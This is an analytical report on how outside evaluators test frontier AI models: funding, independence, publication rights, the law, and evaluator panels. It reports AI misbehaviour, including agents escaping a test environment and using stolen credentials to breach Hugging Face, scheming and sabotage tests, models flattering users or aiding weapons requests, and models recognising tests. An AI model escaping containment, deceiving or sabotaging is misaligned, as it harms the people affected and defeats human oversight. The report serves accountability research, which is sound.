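Another option is to choose tasks that a computer can score. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and evaluators can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. But relying on such tasks would skew the assessment. METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. These abilities are harder to score automatically, and they matter for judging whether an agent could escape human control.

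### Ways of paying

Developers could pay evaluators a fee. The companies creating the risk would then bear the cost, and funding could grow with the number of models. But a developer can decline to hire the same evaluator again, so an evaluator that wants another contract may choose easier tests or describe a worrying result more gently. Rules against tying payment to findings don't remove this incentive.

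Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in management's favour. The Enron case is stronger evidence against auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit than against audit fees, since listed companies still pay their auditors.

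Some evaluators refuse fees but accept free computing credits. The developer can withdraw the credits or reduce usage limits, and an evaluator that fears this may avoid disputes with the developer. Ee and colleagues wanted NIST to set minimum standards for the time, funding and computing that developers provide. They acknowledged that this support could conflict with evaluators' independence and suggested public funding or computing as a remedy.

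Donations free evaluators from depending on the companies for money, but donors can also withdraw their support. Their interests may influence which risks an evaluator studies, and a donor who is very worried about catastrophe may prefer evaluators who share that worry. Having many donors reduces the power of each. METR lists a wide range of donors, including foundations, individuals and AISI, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier described a policy that allowed some of these donations, with limits.

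When governments fund red-teaming, ministers and legislators control the money. They can cut it after an election or move it to risks that matter more to them. They may also discourage public criticism of companies whose investment they want. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests that governments develop themselves from tests developed by contractors, by third parties with grants, and by AI companies. Contractors and grant recipients may be freer than civil servants to disagree with a minister, but they still depend on the government for their next contract or grant.

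Government funding doesn't always make testers fully independent of the companies. The British package that increased AISI's budget also includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from AISI, but the government could lose those credits if it falls out with the two companies, whose models AISI tests.

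A pooled industry fund makes each evaluator less dependent on any one developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a small example, has supported safety research since October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Contributors can still stop paying, and evaluators may hesitate to criticise a practice that all the contributors share.

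### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a much larger pool, the AI Assessment Fund, to pay for independent assessments. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital expenditure of $19 billion to $100 billion. At the prices in the worked comparison, $10 million would pay for five of the larger engagements.

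The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need experience in red-teaming and strong security, and would have to stop working with a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

One objection is that competitors who pool money may breach antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would help, and they cite the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute originally ran. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, has managed the fund since then. An assessment fund would need a rule for replacing its manager without handing control to the companies.

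The fund would also be voluntary unless a government made it compulsory. A company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing, and one that never joined could save money while its rivals paid. Because the formula is based on capital expenditure, it could also miss much of what developers spend on renting computing power for AI, which they generally count as an operating expense.

Rotating assessors might make them more independent but less effective. A new team has to learn the company's systems and rebuild its tests, and few organisations can do the work. It might be better to rotate the lead assessor while keeping some of the technical staff.

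Most importantly, the fund couldn't make a company give assessors access to its models. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access and that payment is only one source of bias, since assessors may also own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. In the long run, Koivula and Tlaie recommend accreditation, lower insurance premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, and clear liability for harm. They concede that AI risks are difficult to insure because they are global in scale.

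The proposal would still be considerably better than direct fees, because no company could punish an assessor by cancelling its contract. It would work best if the law also required companies to contribute and provide access.

### The unpaid evaluator

An evaluator can take no fees from a developer and still depend on it for computing and for access to future models. METR is close to this case. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Barnes says that several companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't carrying out an engagement for them.

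In the worked comparison, free model usage would save the evaluator about a third of the total cost in both engagements. Donors could cover that cost instead, as Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch shows. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so even a well-funded evaluator could still lose its ability to test models before release.

METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the assessment and some of its judgements. It let companies withdraw without public notice before they approved the use of their information, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

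METR stands by its conclusions and has reasons to resist pressure from developers. Its donors expect honest findings, it works with several companies, and a developer that cut off a respected evaluator might face public criticism. Because METR discloses its dependence on developers, readers can give extra weight to the damaging findings it still published and be more cautious about what it may have left out.

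Refusing fees makes an evaluator more independent of the developer, but not fully independent. Evaluators could reduce the remaining dependence by using donated money for work on public models and by asking developers to guarantee credits for a fixed period. Guaranteed access to future models would help more, especially if a developer couldn't end it because of an unwelcome report.

### What to test first

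When money is short, evaluators have to decide what to leave out. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security, advises them to start by establishing who will use the result and which findings would change that person's decision (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). It advises them to then begin with lightweight tests, investigate further where they find a signal, and state the limitations in their report.

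Suppose the smaller team in the worked comparison is helping a developer decide whether to release a model to everyone or only to approved cyber defenders. The developer would restrict the model if it could break into a well-defended company network. The team could drop its general coding tests and try the model three times on each of its ten hardest network attacks. Those 30 attempts would cost $6,000.

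If the model succeeds every time on several of these attacks, the developer already has good reason to restrict it. If it succeeds only once or twice, the team could spend $20,000 on 100 more attempts at those attacks to estimate how often it succeeds. That would leave $14,000 for 70 attempts on a later version.

If the model fails every time, the team should keep testing, because three attempts can easily miss an attack that succeeds only occasionally. After checking that refusals or a broken tool didn't cause the failures, the team could spend much of the remaining budget on the most dangerous attack.

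UK AISI's summary of the consensus among an international network of government institutes says evaluators should keep quality checks such as transcript analysis even when resources are limited. At 15 minutes each, the first 30 transcripts would take one person about a day to read, so skipping them would save the team little time.

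## Independence and the right to publish

Evaluators need the freedom to report problems as well as the time and money to find them. Companies and evaluators often call external red-teaming "independent", but the word covers at least seven things, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

| Part of independence | What it means for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Ownership | No AI company owns or controls it |
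| Funding | Its income doesn't depend on the company it tests |
| Choice of evaluator | Someone other than the developer selects it |
| Choice of method | It decides what to test and how |
| Control of the text | It decides what its report says |
| Freedom to publish | It can release its findings and evidence without the developer's permission |
| Protection from retaliation | The developer can't punish it for unwelcome findings |

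### Where the parts come apart

An evaluator might favour its owner, and it might also be biased against its owner's rivals. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). If Anthropic still has that stake, one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a rival. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But a reader who suspected bias would expect it to run against OpenAI, and so would have more reason to trust a favourable report than a damaging one.

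An evaluator that refuses all fees from developers can have a similar funding problem if its main donor owns shares in an AI company. The donor loses money when an unfavorable report lowers the share price, and the evaluator may not know about the shares.

The choice of evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose one group is good at finding biological risks and another at finding deception. A developer worried about deception can hire the first group, which will report no deception because it didn't look for any. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that a separate body should handle accreditation and funding because safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since Gray Swan tests public models without asking the developers,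 and METR has done the same with Chinese models. The claim is much closer to the truth for tests before release, when only the developer can grant access.

OpenAI's largest safety incident of 2026 became public in July, when the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But in September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing the New York Times, that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation. The letter also cited later research suggesting that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. If these claims are right, METR could have been free to publish whatever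 it liked about that week and still have understated the scale of the incident.

A developer's right to approve an evaluator's text can affect what the evaluator writes even if the developer never requests a change. An evaluator that needs this approval, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, may soften a sentence before the developer sees it. Outsiders could not tell, even by comparing the submitted draft with the published version.

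A contract might let an evaluator publish its conclusion but not its evidence. If the evaluator reports that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but the prompts, transcripts and expert scores stay confidential, readers can't tell whether the questions were hard enough or whether the evaluator mistook the model's refusals for inability. The developer could check, but it has little reason to look for faults in a result it likes.

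When an evaluator reaches an alarming conclusion, the developer at least has a motive to challenge the work. But the developer can also deny the finding in general terms, and the evaluator can't publish the transcripts that would settle the argument. For many purposes, an evaluator would be better off with the right to publish its evidence but not its conclusion, because other experts could then draw the conclusion themselves.

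Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak or instructions for growing a pathogen. A second evaluator or a government institute could examine such evidence in private. The first evaluator could also describe what it left out and state whether the omissions affect its conclusions, as METR's Lucas Sato did for GPT-5.

A developer can retaliate against an evaluator without suing, by not inviting them back, and it can always give another explanation, such as a full schedule or a change of priorities. It can also influence an evaluator with rewards. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is testing. During the evaluation she offers him a job there at four times his salary, so he writes a favourable report and takes the job.

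### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In December 2025 the forum published a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which ends with a checklist. The clauses below deal with independence.

| Clause | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
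| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Taking part despite a conflict, once the evaluator has disclosed it |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor holds in it | The stake itself |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Staff who have recently left the developer, consulted for it in the past or are discussing a job there |

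The open letter discussed below names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. METR applied it in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce in an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health. All three are evaluators, so the standard binds a developer only if the developer accepts it in a contract.

Bak-Coleman argues that the employment clause is too narrow, and gives three examples. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't list his recent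 job there.

These examples show a gap in the standard, but they don't show that any finding was wrong. In the first case, METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in its report, so readers could take them into account. A less forthcoming evaluator could complete the checklist truthfully without disclosing such talks at all.

Other fields already have rules for conflicts of interest. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. American heart associations also count ties to companies that make competing products. Experts with such a tie can join the discussion of a treatment guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

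AI evaluators could copy both rules. Disclosure is the better general rule, because a long ban on former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work. Evaluators could reserve stricter treatment for the most serious conflicts. For example, someone discussing a job with the developer could help run the tests but not write the conclusions.

### The five conditions in the open letter

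In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and all signed in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

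1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment or reward depends on what they find.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Companies embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. Evaluators can report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
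3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak promptly and without filtering to the board. Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Companies can use it only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
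4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can expect to keep after a damaging report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can also speak candidly and one-to-one with relevant staff.

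Some of these conditions go well beyond AEF-1. Clause 2.2 rules out control by the company under evaluation, whereas the signatories don't want any frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator. Goodfire could probably meet this condition if Anthropic's investment is a small stake without any control, but the letter has no threshold for acceptable ownership.

The third condition covers evidence as well as findings, so it also addresses the case of the evaluator that can publish only its conclusion. Its weak point is the list of permitted redactions. A company could describe almost any detail of its training methods as intellectual property, and the signatories don't say who would settle a dispute over such a claim. A neutral referee with access to the full text could settle it.

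### OpenAI's terms

Four days later OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas of work and seven principles. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote that access should let assessors challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards.

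The first area is the company's safety cases. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model, testable against evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's staff met the case's conditions. They would also ask whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.

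The second area is safeguards, which assessors would get grey-box access to test. They would check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

Much of OpenAI's position fits the open letter. The company wants several assessors with different expertise and expects them to examine training and internal use as well as released models. Evaluators have also proposed working from a developer's claims. In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research recommends that evaluators verify or falsify these claims and report publicly. But a developer can leave a danger out of its safety case by making no claim about it, so assessors need the right to add claims of their own, such as "no agent used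 inside the company can reach the public internet".

The two sets of terms differ most clearly over publication. OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish, and to be able to request redactions. The signatories accept redactions within limits but don't give developers separate time to fix problems.

OpenAI has a good reason for its term. If an evaluator publishes a working jailbreak on Monday and the developer needs until Friday to block it, attackers can use it for four days. Software security has long handled this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which the researcher Nicholas Carlini said that AI had no comparable rules about whom to tell and when.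 A flaw in a model may also affect every company that builds products on that model, which makes it harder to decide whom to warn.

Evaluators also have good reasons to want a deadline for publication. Many of their findings aren't flaws that a company can patch in a week. If a model tends to deceive its users, the developer may need months of further training to reduce the problem, and may never be sure it has succeeded. A finding about capability, such as that a model can break into a well-defended network, may leave nothing to repair. Without a deadline, a developer could use the time allowed for fixes to keep a report from the public until after the model's release, when it can no longer influence the decision to release it.

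The two positions are compatible if the delay covers only material that would help an attacker and ends on a fixed date. An evaluator could announce at once that it had found a universal jailbreak, and publish the method 30 days later whether or not the developer had fixed it. If publishing on that date would still put people in danger, the developer could ask for an extension, but a third party should decide whether to grant it.

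The word "request" also matters in OpenAI's term on redactions. An assessor can refuse a request unless the contract gives the company a right to approve the text, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone judging a particular engagement therefore needs to know the contract's terms as well as the published principles.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the employees who answer their questions. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

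OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no details of what each person had done. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

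Korbak gave a different account. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had checked with his managers.

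Wang's case had no stated connection with METR. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She wrote that the department didn't, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

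The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its investigation, and it may have legitimate reasons to protect the details. The former employees have an interest in how people see their conduct, and Korbak's account of the stated reason depends on a conversation. Both sides could be sincere if Korbak shared something he thought the investigation required but OpenAI's managers thought he should have withheld.

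The dispute could still affect later evaluations. Employees who saw a colleague lose his job after working closely with METR may answer evaluators' questions more cautiously, whatever the reason for his dismissal. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. But OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors in November, so it did not abandon its wider commitment.

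The open letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, and its fifth gives them candid conversations with staff, but neither explicitly protects the staff. A company could honour the letter's terms towards METR and still discourage its employees from talking. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. With written rules, employees would know what they could share, and the company could show which rule someone had broken.

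### Safe harbour for testers without a contract

Many testers have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary customer accounts, and the terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may lose their account or face a legal threat for reporting it.

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, the company commits not to sue researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy. In a technical one, it commits not to suspend their accounts for the research. Researchers need both, because an account ban can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit and costs the company almost nothing.

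Developers can object that they often can't tell a researcher from a criminal, since both send the same prompts. A blanket promise to protect researchers would give criminals an excuse if caught. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting is better for dangerous subjects like biology, but it may exclude capable people without an institution. Anyone could use an appeal process, but only after a suspension has interrupted their work.

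Speakers at the 2024 workshop broadly supported stronger legal protection for researchers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, pointed out that existing protections were written for software security. A researcher who shows that a model leaks passwords may have better legal protection than one who shows that it discriminates or gives harmful advice. Geiger wanted the law to cover both kinds of research explicitly.

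The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has since gone furthest in protecting independent evaluators. Companies that sign it commit to give some evaluators free access after a model's release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data, and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which the company normally can't use to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the compromise described above.

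The Code's promise covers evaluators to whom a company gives access under its published criteria. Whether it also protects someone with only a customer account, the person Longpre and colleagues most wanted to protect, is less clear. Even established evaluators don't consider the matter settled, since the open letter of September 2026 demanded, among other things, protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

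### One intellectual circle

Critics of the leading evaluators worry instead that the evaluators, their funders and some of the companies' staff belong to the same small community. Much of that community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have put large sums into preventing AI catastrophe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same people on the boards of several members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer had also been a founding adviser to Transluce.

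*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives share the concern. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An employee also left Anthropic to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

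These replies are reasonable but incomplete. Christiano wasn't a board member during the investigation, as METR points out, but someone may already have expected the appointment. Such ties are common because the field is small, but that doesn't make them harmless. The best evidence in METR's favour is that it has continued to publish findings that embarrass the companies.

Critics also suspect that evaluators with friends at an AI company might go easy on it, and that evaluators who have spent years worrying about AI catastrophe might see danger too readily. Disclosing personal ties helps with the first problem. The second calls for evaluators with different backgrounds, because people who share assumptions may all neglect the same risk. For example, a community focused on loss of control could pay too little attention to fraud or harm to children, even if its members are honest.

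Bringing in outsiders also has drawbacks. Companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and have few ties to this community, but they depend on clients for their income. They would also need time to learn methods that METR and Apollo have spent years developing. Using several organisations with different viewpoints, which is the open letter's second condition, is better than replacing one group with another.

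### What the law requires

Most of the terms above are voluntary. The table separates legal duties to test from duties to disclose and from promises.

| Rule | What it requires on outside evaluation | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but can use their own staff | Binding duty to test |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must use independent external evaluators, with two exemptions | Commitment by companies that choose to sign |
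| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they use outside assessors | Binding duty to disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Binding duty to disclose, from January 2027 |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators meet its conditions and complete its checklist | Voluntary unless a contract includes it |
| Open letter and OpenAI's principles | The terms described above | No legal force of their own |

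The Code of Practice comes closest to a legal duty to bring in outside evaluators. Signatories commit to external evaluation in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

The exemptions cover comparably safe models and companies that can't find qualified evaluators. The company itself judges whether its model is comparably safe. If it can't find evaluators, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But a company that offered evaluators unattractive terms could get the same exemption as one that searched hard.

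The strength of the commitment depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Because the Code lets companies choose their evaluators, a strict definition matters more than it would if a regulator chose them.

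SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. The law still has some effect, because the state can fine a company for a false statement, and admitting that nobody outside had tested a model might be embarrassing.

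SB 53 also protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach and likewise doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys stronger schemes proposed by lawmakers, officials and companies. The same organisation warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, if a law reduced a company's liability whenever it had a clean report but let it choose the evaluator, the company would have a financial reason to pick the one least likely to find problems.

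## Panels of evaluators and testing by rival developers

A developer that relies on one evaluator is limited by that evaluator's blind spots. Three arrangements bring in other points of view. In a panel, several evaluators test the same model. Under rotation, a developer must change evaluators after a set number of years or releases. In cross-testing, developers test each other's models.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Example |
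|---|---|---|
| Panel | Common at some leading developers | Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5 |
| Formal rotation | Only proposed | The AI Assessment Fund would limit how long an assessor can work with one company |
| Cross-testing of released models | One published exchange | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 |
| Cross-testing before release | Only proposed | Elon Musk's plan of September 2026 |

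No frontier developer has publicly adopted a rule for rotating evaluators. Evaluators tend to stay for years. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release, and METR was still testing OpenAI's models in June 2026.

### Nine evaluators, but not nine opinions

OpenAI named nine organisations to the Future of Life Institute as evaluators of GPT-5. Five worked on biological risks and three on cyberattacks. Only METR was listed for the automation of AI research and for a model's ability to copy itself and operate without control, so the other eight would probably not have caught a mistake METR made there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much smaller panel, but its two named members, UK AISI and Apollo, both looked for misalignment, so each could catch the other's mistakes.

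A panel's findings can also depend on a single final step. Google told the Institute that its outside testers choose their own methods and hand over their data and analysis. Google's staff then rate how harmful the outputs are and write the reports. If the staff rate one kind of harm too leniently, the error affects every tester's findings.

Developers also need a rule for combining results. Taking every reported flaw seriously is better than going by majority vote, because a single working jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard fails. Suppose three independent evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding a flaw. At least one will find it 94% of the time, but two or more will find it only 65% of the time. This rule also lets through more false alarms. If each evaluator raises one 5% of the time, a panel of three will raise at least one about 14% of the time. That is usually acceptable,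 since another evaluator can try to reproduce the finding.

### Worked example: a shared blind spot

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators has a 40% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

Now suppose that 30 of those 40 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three share. In 30% of cases, the flaw is of a kind that none of them can find. In the other 70%, each misses it one time in seven, which keeps each evaluator's overall miss rate at 40%. The chance that all three miss it is now

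0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302, or about 30%.

| Who tests the model | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 40% |
| Three with independent mistakes | 6.4% |
| Three with the shared blind spot | 30.2% |
| Ten with the shared blind spot | 30.0% |
| Two with independent mistakes | 16% |
| Three with the shared blind spot, plus a weaker one who misses 70% of flaws but makes independent mistakes | 21% |

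Adding seven more evaluators of the same kind removes almost none of the remaining risk, while adding one fairly weak evaluator who uses a different method removes almost a third of it. Two evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated do better than ten who miss the same problems.

A shared blind spot makes a set of clean reports less reassuring. If there was a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw before testing, a clean report from one of these evaluators lowers it to about 9%. Clean reports from three evaluators lower it to 1.6% if they are independent, but only to 7% if they share the blind spot.

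The 30 points are an assumption, and nobody has measured the figure for a real panel. Comparing the evaluators' reports can't reveal it, because a flaw that everyone missed isn't in any of them. Researchers can get some idea by planting a flaw. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model through an API, did not. One exercise can't establish a rate, and a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. But the result suggests that four teams with only API access would have been a much weaker panel than the one Anthropic assembled.

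Limited access is probably the most common source of shared blind spots. In the experiment by Che and colleagues described earlier, none of five prompt-based attacks recovered much of the knowledge that fine-tuning brought back. Five evaluators who each used one of those attacks would have wrongly agreed that the knowledge was mostly gone. A model that recognises tests could also mislead a whole panel.

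Evaluators from different organizations can also share a method. OpenAI built its scheming tests with Apollo, which also tests Anthropic's models. If OpenAI and Apollo both tested a new Claude model for scheming, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes unresolved questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. While the methods are this immature, it makes sense to choose evaluators with different backgrounds and give one access to the model's activations, another access to fine-tuning and a third access to the finished product. Their work still needs some overlap, because otherwise only one evaluator would test for each risk.

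### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

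The access was black-box. OpenAI (2025) used a public API, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

| Test | Set-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password | Users try to extract a secret from the system prompt | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
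| Factual questions | No web access; the model may decline to answer | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 agent scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; there was almost no overall difference between the companies |

Anthropic focused on what the models might try to do in difficult simulated situations. It found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more worrying than either Claude model, and were willing to help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. The Claude models were more successful at subtle sabotage. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users and endorsed their harmful decisions. None appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment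 tests* (2025).

OpenAI said Anthropic's tests supported its finding that reasoning models tend to be safer, and largely confirmed its research priorities. It also valued scenarios that it didn't normally emphasise, such as whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". Anthropic said no single team could explore all the useful ways of testing a model. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall, but wanted more standard software to make future exchanges easier.

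The comparisons between the companies' models are less reliable than the individual failures. OpenAI tested Claude with some prompts that human red-teamers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models, and it had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Claude may therefore have done well partly because nobody had searched for its particular weaknesses. When Anthropic tested several developers' models by itself in July 2026, it similarly warned that different failure rates could partly mean its researchers hadn't found the version of a scenario most likely to make each model fail.

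OpenAI treated its rival fairly in at least one important respect. OpenAI's automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak test, and the company could have published those scores without checking them. Instead, its researchers read many of the transcripts and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. However, OpenAI answered several criticisms of its older models by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month.

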